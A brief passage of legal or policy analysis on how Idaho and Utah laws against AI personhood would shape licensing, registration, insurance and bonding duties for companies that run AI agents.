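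These laws would prevent Idaho or Utah from creating electronic persons, and would probably prevent an agent from owning its bond. If Utah goes ahead with its idea of licensing medical AI, it would presumably have to issue the licence to the company that runs the system. But neither law seems to stop either state from making a company register its agents, insure them or fund a bond, because those duties would belong to the company.
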